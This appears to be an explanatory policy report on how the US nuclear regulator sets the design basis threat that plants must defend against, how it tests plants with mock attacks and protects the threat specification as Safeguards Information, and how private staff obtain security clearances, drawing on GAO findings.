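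Since 1999 the analysts had been developing questions to screen each ability an attacker might have. They first set aside abilities already in the threat and those that a foreign military was more likely to use than terrorists. For the rest, they asked what kind of group had used the ability, whether that group operated in the United States, and whether the attack took place in a stable country or one at war. They also asked how often attackers had used the ability, how easily they could get it, and whether the target had been as well guarded as a nuclear plant. So a weapon common in a civil war might fail the screening if it would be hard to obtain in the United States or move there unnoticed.

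These questions still left a lot to judgement. The analysts set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but decided the authorities would be more likely to detect a bigger cell before it attacked. They also concluded that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily converge on one plant. For the waterborne bomb, they picked a size that would badly damage a plant's cooling-water intake, since a bigger one would add little. They left out infiltration by air because terrorists had seldom used it against fixed sites. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information that contradicted these choices, but they told GAO that the size of a future attack was uncertain.

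The draft then went to the industry and other interested parties. The NRC asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against and what that would cost.

| Part of the threat | Industry's main objection | Staff's final proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | A larger number than before | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Too large to be likely, and some sites lacked the land for barriers | The smaller size that the industry had suggested | Accepted |
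| Weapons | Some were too costly to defend against, or typical of an enemy state | Some of the disputed weapons removed | Two more weapons removed |
| Inside help | No cost-effective defence against a violent insider | Violent insider kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood through checks on staff |
| Weight each attacker carries | None reported | A limit that still allowed attackers to move quickly | A lower limit |

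The Nuclear Energy Institute had estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost between $1 million and $7 million per site, and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It said another would make the plants' existing ballistic shielding obsolete. The staff removed some weapons on the grounds that attackers had rarely used them. They kept one that, by their own analysis, had been common in terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

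The commissioners removed two weapons from the description of the attacker that nuclear plants must stop, even though investigators had found one in caches inside the United States and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. They gave no reason in the memorandum recording the decision. One commissioner wrote that the weapons were characteristic of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the evidence showed an increased chance of their use, but wanted staff to study whether a private force could reasonably be expected to face them. A third wanted to include both weapons, and told GAO that he supported one because the defence against it was affordable.

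NRC officials said that the staff had changed its proposals after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, and not because the industry objected. GAO concluded that the staff had made changes the industry recommended even though the intelligence had not changed. It did not say that the industry had dictated the changes, but said that the process created the opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, from the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), called the findings shocking and said they detailed inappropriate influence. The evidence supports GAO's more careful wording, because the staff did not yield to the industry on the violent insider, and the drafts alone can't show why analysts changed their minds about the bomb.

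GAO recommended that a separate office collect the industry's comments, so that analysts could assess the threat without hearing what defending against it would cost. It also asked the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for what is unreasonable to ask of a private guard force. The NRC replied that it had let analysis and consultation overlap in 2003 only to save time after the September 11 attacks, and had since gone back to doing the analysis first. It rejected any suggestion that its decisions were arbitrary, and said that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement.

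GAO's web page for *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) lists every recommendation as implemented. This is reasonably clear for the first, since analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before taking any responsibility for outside comments, and a different branch evaluates those comments first. GAO closed the recommendation on criteria by citing the 2007 rule, which added new kinds of attack and clarified the regulation on enemy states. But in that rule the NRC rejected detailed criteria as "unduly restrictive". GAO had said it wanted only general criteria, and the rule does offer one, the legal limit on guards' weapons. The rule doesn't explain how the commissioners should weigh cost, or why they would exclude a weapon that terrorists already have.

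The same difficulty will arise wherever operators both receive an assessment of what attackers can do and pay for the defences against them. Governments need the operators' knowledge, since only the plants could tell the NRC that some sites lacked the land for wider barriers. But the land available at a site has no bearing on how large a bomb terrorists can build. If officials negotiate both questions together, they may lower the estimate of the attacker to make the defence affordable, and later readers will mistake the lower figure for an intelligence finding.

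In 2003 one commissioner proposed a way to keep them apart. The NRC would set the larger bomb as the general standard and exempt sites without enough land, which would prepare for a smaller one. It would then have known exactly which plants fell short and by how much, and could have asked the government to cover the difference. His colleagues did not adopt the proposal, and lowering the standard for everyone left the NRC without that record.

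Secrecy also makes the bargaining one-sided. While the 2007 rule was open for comment, the NRC showed the draft guidance to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which had the necessary clearance and was helping plants to plan, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. It refused other groups because they had no need to know. The NRC said that it had not shared the documents to get comments on the rule and had accepted no private comments. Even so, citizens who wanted the rule to assume a stronger attacker had to argue without the numbers that the industry's representatives could see.

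### Urgent news between revisions

A new rule would come too late to help a plant facing an imminent attack, so the NRC also issues threat advisories. The on-call team behind them, the Information Assessment Team, consists of staff from headquarters and the regional offices. It assesses every reported threat to a licensed site, and anyone can reach it at any hour through the agency's operations center. NRC staff also work with the FBI and the Department of Energy to check offers to sell nuclear material on the black market.

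Plants also send information to the NRC. In 2005 the agency asked them to report security events within 15 minutes so that it could alert others quickly. GAO describes one plant that put extra armed responders on duty because the national threat level had risen.

The commissioners did not want plants to depend on this system. In 2003 they affirmed the staff's assumption that an attack might come without a specific warning, though there could be a general one.

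### Testing the assumption with mock attacks

The NRC tests plants through force-on-force inspections, in which a trained team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. An inspection usually includes three mock attacks over three days, and both sides use laser equipment instead of live weapons. After the 2003 revision, the NRC began inspecting each site every three years instead of every eight.

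By November 2005 the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites. It told GAO that plants had generally performed well. GAO read nine of the reports and found problems or matters needing correction in four. At one site the mock attackers destroyed three of their four targets because nothing had slowed them down enough for the guards to arrive. The plant agreed to add locks and move its guards.

Elsewhere, GAO staff watched three exercises in which the guards did worse. Some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area each time, and in two exercises they reached their targets, though it was unclear whether they should have counted as already stopped. In two of the exercises, guards left their outside posts once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, leaving unguarded a gap the attackers had opened in the perimeter. The guards assumed there were no more attackers,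 which would have been a serious mistake against a real force with one more member.

The company spent another $37 million over the next six months. It raised its guard posts, demolished buildings that could hide attackers, and put more guards near the vital equipment. It passed the repeat inspection. This is good evidence that the tests find weaknesses and companies fix them.

The tests were still easier than a real attack. Plants knew the date eight to twelve weeks ahead. In the exercises GAO saw, the day and night attacks followed the same schedule and usually began soon after the agreed start time. Before one attack, an employee taking part in a safety check made gestures that may have revealed the targets. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards won, so a plant that stopped the attackers at its outer defences never had to show that the inner ones worked.

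The mock attackers must also stay within the design basis threat, so they may not bring more people, larger explosives or weapons outside the list. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was essentially limited to attacks similar to the design basis threat. The commissioners had recently approved tests against a stronger force, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly won the first two exercises. To learn how quickly defences fail against a stronger force, the regulator would need to run such tests at weak plants too.

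### Whether the 2025 order changed the attacker

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." The agency published its proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, in June 2026, with comments due by July 27. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the announcement that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

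The order had not changed the public description of the threat by mid-July 2026. The version of § 73.1 in force on July 16 still contained the attributes from the 2007 rule, and the NRC did not list a change to the threat among the major provisions of its proposal. Those provisions concern how plants protect themselves. They would replace detailed instructions with broader goals and give plants more choice in how they meet them. They would also change the rules on cyber security, staff access, training and the handling of Safeguards Information, and let storage sites for used fuel outside a reactor's protected area adopt security suited to their own risks.

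The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also changes drug testing and other rules, would save between $561 million and about $1 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule's clear objective was to save owners money and that it would let them dramatically weaken their defences. The NRC says the changes would maintain protection against credible threats.

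If the rules require less evidence that a plant could stop the assumed attacker, the plant's protection can fall even though that attacker stays the same. The proposal's effect will therefore depend heavily on what plants must still demonstrate, including in mock attacks. Outsiders also cannot tell from the unchanged public text whether the figures in the secret guidance have changed since the order.

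## Releasing the nuclear attacker specification to plant staff

The engineer who lays out a nuclear plant's vehicle barriers needs to know how large a bomb the barriers must keep at a distance, and whoever draws up the guard roster needs to know how many attackers to expect. The NRC's analysts derive these figures largely from classified reports, but many people who use them have no security clearance. The NRC therefore issues the figures as Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but illegal to disclose without permission.

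The NRC can release the figures more widely than the reports behind them because the figures are much less likely to expose an informant. An attacker who obtained them would still learn how large a force to bring.

### The legal basis and the public list

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC restrict the spread of information only where a law gives it the power to do so. Congress gave it one such power in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Act. That section requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of a licence holder's or applicant's detailed security measures if disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

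Congress requires the NRC to apply only "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect the public when it restricts Safeguards Information. The NRC may not keep the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments from the public, or withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. Courts can review a decision to designate information as Safeguards Information, using the procedure for Freedom of Information Act disputes.

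Section 147 lists an operator's own plans, procedures and equipment, but not a description of the attacker, which the NRC added by regulation. Section 73.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Safeguards Information*, requires anyone who produces, receives or acquires Safeguards Information to protect it. Section 73.22 publicly lists what the category covers, including the plant's security plan, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, lock combinations, the size and weapons of the guard force, and any part of an inspection report that reveals a weakness the plant has not yet fixed. It also lists "the adversary characteristics document" and guidance on applying the design basis threat.

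Adding the attacker specification to the list was reasonable. Someone who knows what attacker a plant has prepared for can estimate how strong its defences are, so disclosure would plausibly make sabotage more likely. But the list covers only unclassified information, so the NRC can use this route only if the specification leaves out every classified fact that went into it.

Some reactors that do not generate power come under lighter rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling*. The people who run them go through the same checks but may keep documents in a locked file drawer instead of a security container. The list of protected information for these reactors does not name the adversary characteristics document.

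### Who may read it

An employee must first have a need to know. An engineer designing the barriers needs to know the size of the bomb, for example, but probably not the number of attackers. The employee then gives fingerprints, and the FBI checks them against its criminal records. Finally, someone must judge the employee trustworthy and reliable, based on a background check or another NRC-approved method. People in certain occupations are exempt from the checks but not from the need-to-know rule.

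The biggest difference from a security clearance is that no federal agency has to sponsor the employee. The plant holds the information and is legally responsible for protecting it, so in practice the plant decides which staff need it and whether they are trustworthy. A security chief who knows that the barrier engineer needs the bomb size can arrange access without first persuading an official.

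Staff must keep a document under their control while using it. Afterwards they must lock it in an unlabelled security container, unless it is in an alarm station or another room that authorised people occupy continuously. Each page is marked "Safeguards Information", and the first page also has the name of the person who decided that the document belonged in that category and a warning of civil and criminal penalties.

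Staff may copy a document as far as their work requires without the originator's consent, but only on equipment that does not let unauthorised people recover the pages from its memory or over a network. The plant needs this freedom because it has to build the attacker's characteristics into its own security plan, drawings and drills. If every copy required consent, as passing on an intelligence report does, the plant would have to go back to the NRC each time it revised one of them.

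A plant may send these documents by ordinary first-class mail if it uses two sealed envelopes and nothing on the outer one indicates what is inside. To send a document electronically, it must use equipment or encryption that the NRC has approved, and it must prepare the document on a computer that is not connected to any network that unauthorised people can use. The electronic restrictions do not apply in an emergency, so a guard can report an attack without first finding a secure telephone.

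Under the U.S. Code, anyone who violates the rules faces civil fines, whether or not they hold an NRC licence, and the Act's criminal penalties can also apply. A journalist or a contractor's former employee could therefore be liable, as well as the plant.

### Compared with Secret information

The table compares this route with access to information classified as Secret. Its cost and time entries follow from the steps each route requires.

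| | Safeguards Information | Secret information |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company holding the information, for its own staff | A federal agency, which must sponsor the person and find them eligible; an official then decides which reports they need |
| Checks | Need-to-know, an FBI criminal history check and a judgement of trustworthiness | A government background investigation, a nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know |
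| Cost | Mainly the checks, a security container and a stand-alone computer | The investigation and, if the company is to keep documents, a facility clearance and approved storage and computers |
| Time | As long as the records check and the company's own enquiries take | Usually longer, since the person must find a sponsor before the investigation starts |
| Reach | Anyone whose work requires it and who passes the checks, including contractors and local police | People with clearances, apart from emergencies and one-time exceptions |

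Police face fewer requirements than the table suggests. The NRC presumes that the information protection procedures of federal, state, tribal and local law enforcement agencies are adequate, so a sheriff's office does not have to set up a new system before studying the plan for a plant it may have to help defend.

Wider distribution increases the risk of a leak, because each additional reader could disclose the document and the checks are lighter than those for a clearance. That risk is tolerable for a specification but would not be for raw intelligence, because an agency cannot undo the exposure of an informant. If the attacker specification leaked, the NRC could raise the number of attackers in it and plants could strengthen their defences, at considerable expense.

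### Regulatory Guide 5.69

The NRC also uses this category for advice on applying the specification. Regulatory Guide 5.69, first issued in 2007, describes methods that NRC staff will accept for designing a plant's defences against the sabotage threat. The public notice of the revised version, the NRC's *Guidance for the Application of Radiological Sabotage Design-Basis Threat* (2022), gives the title, the reasons for the revision and the staff to contact for access. The guide itself is available only to affected licence holders and "cleared stakeholders" who qualify and can show a need to know.

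The NRC gave two reasons for the revision. Inspections, mock attacks and enforcement cases had shown where plants needed clearer guidance. The NRC had also changed its security requirements since 2007, and it altered the attacker's characteristics to match. It did not cite new intelligence, though intelligence may have influenced the changes. The public can therefore learn that the description of the attacker changed, but not whether the attacker became stronger.

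The revision took more than six years. On December 23, 2015, the NRC emailed a draft to stakeholders who qualified for access, without announcing it to the public, and gave them until March 7, 2016, to comment. The staff then sent a proposal to the commissioners, who gave instructions in November 2021, and the guide came out in March 2022. The comments and the NRC's responses are also Safeguards Information. Employees who need to read an existing document can get it quickly by this route, but the route does not speed up the writing of new ones.

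A company may propose its own method instead of following a regulatory guide, but it must still show that the method would defeat the assumed attacker. To do that, it needs the information in the guide about the attacker's characteristics.

### A conclusion without its evidence

Plant staff who qualify can read what the attacker carries, but they do not see the intelligence that led the NRC to choose those weapons, so they cannot judge how well the evidence supports each part of the specification.

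It matters that plant staff know how the figures were set, because the figures rest on very different kinds of reasoning. In 2003, for example, the NRC based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells, but it reduced the assumed size of the vehicle bomb after companies objected. An engineer who sees only the two figures would have no reason to trust one more than the other. If she knew their history, she might spend any spare money on a stronger vehicle barrier before hiring another guard.

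Plant staff could compare GAO's 2006 study with the specification to work out which figures were compromises, at least for 2003. They may also be able to read the comments on the 2022 revision if they can show a need to know. Neither source replaces the underlying reports.

The missing evidence usually does little harm, because a plant must meet the specification whatever its basis and the NRC is responsible for the choice. The evidence matters more when a plant is deciding whether to do more than the NRC requires, or how to respond when something looks wrong. GAO saw guards leave their posts after counting the expected number of attackers. They had treated that number as a fact about the enemy, when the NRC had chosen it as the number to prepare for.

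### Contractors and reactor designers

Companies that work for a plant do not get access automatically. A firm hired to design a blast wall has to know the size of the bomb, so each employee who will see the figure must have a need to know and pass the checks. The firm must also protect the document as the plant does.

The same rules are harder on companies that design new reactors. They need the attacker specification years before they have a site or a guard force, because designing thick walls around vital pumps costs less than adding them later. The NRC's recent licensing rules for new types of reactor require designers to consider safety and security together. The NRC's draft guide for these applicants, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Requirements for Physical Protection of Licensed Activities* (2024), refers them to three other guides that contain Safeguards Information, including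 Regulatory Guide 5.69.

Under the same licensing rules, an applicant need not defend against sabotage if it can show that radiation doses outside the site would stay below set limits even after attackers of the assumed kind disabled the reactor's cooling and perhaps breached the surrounding structures. The analysis must assume that the operator's own attempts to limit the damage fail. A designer without access to the specification would struggle to establish what such attackers could destroy, so it has to complete the security paperwork before it can seek this exemption, one of the largest possible savings.

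### Disputes in licensing hearings

People who oppose a licence can sometimes argue their case in an NRC hearing. A citizens' group might claim that a planned barrier stands too close to the reactor, but it cannot prove this without knowing the size of the bomb in the specification. The group must ask for access to the specification, and its lawyer and explosives expert must each qualify.

Whoever originated the information decides whether someone in a hearing needs to know it. If the NRC staff also hold the information, they decide instead. This keeps a company from ruling on its opponents' access to a security plan it has filed with the NRC. If the person seeking access disputes the decision, the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, determines whether the need-to-know test can be met.

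The procedure gives opponents a decision-maker other than the staff who refused them, but they must still explain why they need a document without knowing exactly what is in it. The presiding officer decides only what the parties to that case may see, so the procedure doesn't help people who comment on a proposed rule, who are not parties to a hearing. The groups that wanted a stronger design basis threat in 2007 were in this position when the NRC refused to show them the draft guidance.

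New hearing rules will leave less time for such disputes. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), they apply to proceedings that the NRC announces on or after December 3, 2026, and set strict deadlines for completing hearings and issuing decisions. The NRC staff will no longer have to compile a hearing file, and other participants will have less to disclose. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers. It also dropped one that would have made opponents argue the merits of their claims before it decided whether to hear them, which would have been especially hard on a group still waiting for access to a security document.

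### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC did not amend § 73.21, § 73.22 or § 73.23 in 2025 or the first half of 2026. A proposal it published in June 2026 would loosen the rules on electronic handling. Staff could discuss Safeguards Information over commercial communication systems that meet a federal encryption standard, without first getting NRC approval for the system. They could also use a networked computer to view documents through a virtual desktop, which displays a file that stays on a protected server. Draft guidance would cover precautions such as switching off automatic transcription during calls.

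Neither change affects who may have access. The NRC says requiring stand-alone computers is a significant burden, particularly for reactor designers who want to build security in from the start. It also says it has historically expected people to treat Safeguards Information "more like classified information", which it now considers too restrictive for unclassified material.

The designers' difficulty is a good reason for the change, and cyber security has improved since the NRC wrote the old rules. The NRC also argues that strict handling does not fit a design basis threat that focuses on attackers who do not work for a state. This reason is weaker, because someone other than the attackers could steal the specification. A foreign intelligence service is better equipped than a terrorist group to break into a designer's network, and it could keep what it found or pass it on. In 2007 the NRC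 itself said that the design basis threat describes what attackers can do, whoever sponsors them.

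## Clearing private staff and premises

Nuclear plant staff can read the attacker specification without a security clearance, but they would need one to read the intelligence behind it. The security chief of an electricity company or a railway would also need a clearance to read the intelligence, which no regulator has turned into a specification for those industries. Even people with clearances can't read a classified report at their own desks unless the government has also approved the premises.

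### Three routes to a clearance

DHS has run its Private Sector Clearance Program since 2006 for people who protect critical assets but have no federal job, contract, licence or grant, the traditional ways to get a clearance. The law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §662* requires DHS to open the application process to operators, industry councils and information-sharing groups, but does not require it to approve any applicant.

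A federal employee must nominate each applicant. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018), the nominators include DHS liaison staff and officials at the agencies responsible for each industry, who sponsor people for Secret clearances. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011) listed those eligible as industry leaders (such as members of an industry's coordinating council), owners, operators and senior managers with the authority to change how a company protects itself, and subject experts.

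The National Industrial Security Program, created in 1993, covers companies that handle classified information for the government, such as weapons manufacturers. Each company identifies the employees who need access to do their jobs and tells the agency it works for, which decides whether to start the clearance process. The clearance level depends on the work and can be as high as Top Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, administers most of the program and inspects the companies.

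The NRC has its own rules for licence holders that need classified information. Part 25 of its regulations covers staff access, and Part 95 covers premises. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) notes that the national program applies to licensees as well as contractors, and that the NRC is one of 35 agencies outside the Department of Defense for which DCSA provides security services. Few plant employees should need access to classified information, because they receive the specification as Safeguards Information.

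The government typically pays for background investigations of contractors and people DHS sponsors. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2023 that DCSA charged other agencies $420 for the type of investigation used for a Secret clearance and $5,410 for the type used for Top Secret. A defence official told a Senate hearing that letting contractors pay would cost the government more, because they would add overhead and bill the total through their contracts.

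The DHS programme is small. DHS's 2023 *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, which justified the application form, estimated that officials would nominate about 550 people a year, 110 fewer than the previous estimate. By comparison, federal agencies approved about 312,000 clearances for contractors and similar staff in fiscal year 2019, including renewals. If all 550 nominees needed a new Secret investigation, the investigations would cost $231,000, and DHS estimated that handling the requests would cost it about $302,000 a year. Money is therefore unlikely to limit the programme. A more likely limit is that a federal official has to know the person, understand the job and write a justification.

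### From nomination to first briefing

Suppose a DHS official who works with electricity companies decides that one company's security chief should hear classified briefings. The official records the chief's name, employer, job title and contact details, asks whether she is a US citizen, and explains in writing why she needs access and how much. The head of the official's division then has to endorse the request.

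A DHS security specialist then asks the security chief for her Social Security number and her date and place of birth. DHS waits until then so that it collects sensitive details only from people it has agreed to sponsor. She fills in the government's long security questionnaire online and sends DHS her fingerprints, signed statements that her answers are true, and permission to check her credit history.

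DHS runs some initial checks, including comparing her fingerprints with FBI records. It may then grant an interim clearance while the full investigation continues. DCSA carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, although some agencies conduct their own. The programme staff who handled her nomination never see the investigation file.

Federal employees then judge the results against 13 guidelines, which cover foreign influence, debts, drug use and criminal conduct, among other things. An unfavourable finding does not automatically disqualify her, because they also consider how recent the problem is, whether it forms a pattern and what might offset it. If they refuse clearance, she can appeal within the agency, but the courts generally will not review the decision.

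If they approve, she signs a nondisclosure agreement, and DHS adds her to a roster it uses to confirm her status when she visits a classified site. She must also take annual training. Even then, she receives classified information only when an official decides a briefing concerns her work and invites her.

### A lawful place to read

A clearance shows that the government trusts the security chief, but not that her company's building is fit for classified material. Cleaners, visitors and uncleared colleagues may pass her office, and its computers may connect to the internet. She therefore can't bring a classified report back to work or keep her own notes of its classified contents there.

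The simplest solution is to use a government site. DHS and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) have intelligence officers around the country who brief companies. Most of the DHS officers work in fusion centers, which state and local governments run so that police and other agencies can share information about threats. These officers can help visitors use DHS's classified network. The TSA officers work at airports. Agencies can also brief people over secure telephone and video links, but both ends need approved equipment.

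An operator may be far from the nearest officer. GAO counted 62 areas that contained transport companies or systems at higher risk of attack in fiscal year 2023. TSA had assigned officers to 30 of them and DHS to 29, with considerable overlap, and officers based elsewhere covered the rest. The DHS officer for Memphis, for example, worked in Nashville. GAO noted that officials can share classified information more easily when they are in the same area, since they usually share it in person.

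A company that wants to keep classified documents needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company and its premises are suitable. It must then set up a system for spotting employees who might misuse their access and a security programme, which may include visitor logs, badges and separate computers. The government decides separately whether a cleared facility may possess classified material. A cleared company without that permission is known as "non-possessing", and its staff have to read the documents somewhere else.

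An electricity company has a harder time getting into this system than a weapons manufacturer, because the system mainly serves companies that need classified information for government work. DHS has a partial substitute for the system when it shares cyber security information. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, DHS can decide whether an operator's staff are eligible for clearances, and it takes on duties similar to those of a contractor's own security officer. This saves the operator some administration, but the classified documents must still be kept in an approved place.

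Using a government site is probably enough for a company that attends four briefings a year, but it works poorly for one that wants to base its written assumptions about attackers on a classified assessment. Its staff would have to go to the site to compare the assessment with their own network diagrams, discuss what it implies and consult it again when the network changes. If the resulting document repeated classified details, the company could not keep that at its office either.

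### How the government watches cleared companies

Letting companies hold classified documents gives the government more places to inspect. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Its baseline is to review a facility every 12 months if it is allowed to hold classified material or has special arrangements because of foreign ownership, and every 18 months otherwise. In fiscal year 2023, when 9,611 facilities were due for review, DCSA completed 3,618 reviews, or about 38 percent. It completed 4,634 in fiscal year 2025.

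In 2025 DCSA recorded 815 security violations, cases where a company broke rules in a way that could have exposed classified information. Many were data spills, in which classified information turned up on an unclassified computer system. DCSA also recorded more than 1,000 unresolved weaknesses in companies' security. These totals are a poor measure of how safe the average company is, because companies report most violations themselves and cannot report spills they don't notice.

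To find out how the oversight worked in practice, GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about 24 percent of that workforce. All 12 groups criticised the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, which DCSA opened in 2019 to take work off the regional offices. They said it had too few staff, did little to reduce risk and left companies dissatisfied. Judging by its name, the center deals with companies whose staff read classified material away from their own premises, so it matters to any electricity company in that position.

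DCSA officials admitted that they had never comprehensively assessed whether the center worked. This gave GAO a second reason for concern, beyond employees' requests for more staff, which are to be expected when people are asked about their workload. GAO recommended a comprehensive assessment and better tools for spotting regional patterns of risk, and the Department of Defense accepted all four of its recommendations.

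### An electricity company that clears three people

Imagine an electricity company with 1,200 employees. DHS agrees to sponsor the company's security chief, head of network operations and head of personnel for Secret clearances, and starts collecting their information on November 2, 2026.

The most recent waiting times come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment website that reports the figures DCSA gives to an advisory committee on industrial security. They apply to employees of defence contractors. The dates below assume that each stage takes the average time.

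| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the applicant's information | 21 days, to November 23 | 20 days, to November 22 |
| Investigation | 59 days, to January 21 | 97 days, to February 27 |
| Decision | 117 days, to May 18 | 126 days, to July 3 |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The three managers would get their clearances in mid-May 2027. If they had to wait for a quarterly classified session, like those TSA holds for transport companies, they might not hear anything until August. A capability assessment from November would probably still be accurate by then, but a warning would be useless, so a company has good reason to apply before it knows of a particular threat.

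These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If the three applicants each have an independent one in ten chance of being in that group, the chance that at least one is in it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The count also omits the time needed to find a nominator and get the endorsement. But an interim clearance could let someone attend much sooner. DHS also makes its own decisions, so the queue at DCSA may not affect these applicants in the same way.

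More than half of the wait for a Secret clearance is for the decision, which takes almost four months after the investigation ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), a progress report from the body that oversees vetting reform, gave an average of 44 days for Secret investigations and described investigation speeds as the fastest in over a decade. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave a total wait of 156 days for the first quarter of the fiscal year and reported that decisions were already taking longer. The total has since grown by about six weeks.

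### How reliable the waiting times are

Plans based on these figures should leave a wide margin. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked fiscal year 2024 data from seven agencies, ranging from the Department of Defense to the National Capital Planning Commission, against eight of the reporting requirements set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). More than 60 percent of the data was inaccurate or incomplete. Of the waiting-time figures, 86 percent were inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more.

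Most of the timing errors came from a calculation method that did not follow ODNI's guidance and affected figures for 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government. Much of what Congress and the public read between 2020 and 2024 therefore understated how long clearances took. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, so an apparent slowdown between 2024 and 2026 may be partly due to the correction. GAO also found that the official measure leaves out some time at the start of the process.

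Some doubt remained after the correction. *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruitment blog post by Jones, compares two official progress reports. The first gave 104 days for a Secret clearance across the government in one quarter, and the second gave 92 days for the same quarter without explaining the change. The government-wide figure is also far lower than DCSA's figure for contractors, so a company that relies on it could expect its staff to be ready months before they are.

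GAO asked ODNI to set up a process for checking agencies' data and to tell agencies how to check it themselves. ODNI neither agreed nor disagreed, but objected that it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to conduct audits. GAO replied that any agency that collects data can apply the same principles without an audit. When GAO published the report in December 2025, it listed all four of its recommendations as open.

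### Three who know and forty who must act

Suppose the three managers attend a briefing on Norland, the fictional country whose intelligence service recruits employees in pairs. To protect the company, 14 administrators would have to change how they copy sensitive files, 9 personnel staff would have to screen applicants more closely, and 17 managers would have to watch their contractors for signs of recruitment. None of these 40 people has a clearance, and neither does the chief executive, who controls the budget.

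The three managers may discuss the briefing with one another in an approved place, as far as each needs to know. They must not tell the 40 that Norland recruits in pairs, or that a briefing has revealed a new method. The chief executive's seniority does not entitle him to the information. An agency could offer him a one-time read-in, but the security chief can't.

The managers may use unclassified information and their ordinary authority. If the agency has released a tear line, the security chief can circulate it. She can also introduce a rule that two people from different teams must approve each bulk copy, provided she justifies it on public grounds. Before leaving the room, she should ask the officials exactly what she may say and which measures she may order.

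The three managers may not learn about the pairs. DHS's programme normally provides Secret clearances, and an assessment that could expose an informant may well be Top Secret or fall under the stricter rules for intelligence sources. In that case they would get a reduced version, perhaps slightly fuller than the tear line, after waiting more than six months for it.

Solving this problem by clearing the other 40 people would take about 7 percent of the nominations that DHS expected in a year for all industries nationwide. The three cleared managers are most useful if they can turn what they learn into instructions that work without an explanation, and if they know the company well enough to tell officials which unclassified sentence would help the other 40.

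### Confusion among transport operators

Many operators don't get as far as applying for a clearance. For *Surface Transportation Threats* (2024), GAO interviewed 15 operators of railways, buses, public transport and pipelines, 15 government intelligence officers in the field, staff from six fusion centers, and several industry associations. GAO acknowledged that the interviews do not represent the whole industry, but they included the people who ask for clearances and the officials who are supposed to help them.

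Operators and officials misunderstood which part of DHS should start an application, whether there was a limit on how many people each part would sponsor, and whether clearances were for executives or for security staff. GAO thought this might have kept some operators from applying. The FBI and the Departments of Defense and Energy also sponsor transport staff in some circumstances, which added to the confusion.

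DHS had also misunderstood its own rules, and in 2023 it found that two of its agencies, TSA and CISA, had been granting clearances to private staff without the proper authority. That August its chief security officer told them to stop. They could still start applications and recommend decisions, but headquarters would make them. Headquarters planned to ask for the authority to hand the task back, but in October TSA and CISA officials did not know when it would do so.

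TSA started between 34 and 50 clearance applications a year for these operators from fiscal year 2018 to 2023, except in 2022, when it started 124. Officials attributed the jump partly to an order TSA issued after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers in 2021, which required certain operators to name at least two cyber security coordinators who were eligible for a clearance. They also said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made more operators want intelligence on threats from states. The order therefore seems to have done more to prompt applications than years of merely making the process available.

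The confusion may have done little harm at the time. Fourteen of the 15 operators said threats to them were uncommon or mostly criminal, and 13 thought well of the information they received. However, a company that has never attended a classified briefing would struggle to judge what it has missed. GAO's 2023 study of cyber threats was much less positive, but the transport operators were mostly discussing physical attacks, which were rare.

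GAO recommended that the agencies explain the process consistently to their staff and to operators. TSA finished a written procedure in July 2025, trained its staff and sent operators a fact sheet, and GAO closed both recommendations it had made to TSA. CISA emailed its staff a fact sheet once, which GAO considered insufficient because new employees might never see it. DHS's intelligence office issued a policy in December 2024 and expected to finish the remaining work by February 2026, but GAO's page still lists the recommendation to that office as open.

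### Citizenship, foreign ownership and staff turnover

Normally, only US citizens can get a clearance. In compelling circumstances, an agency may give a non-citizen limited access if the person has special expertise and investigators can properly examine the previous ten years of their life. This exception might help an agency that badly needs one foreign engineer's advice, but it is too narrow for routine briefings. A company whose best network specialist is not a citizen usually has to send someone else, and this is harder for AI companies that recruit researchers from around the world.

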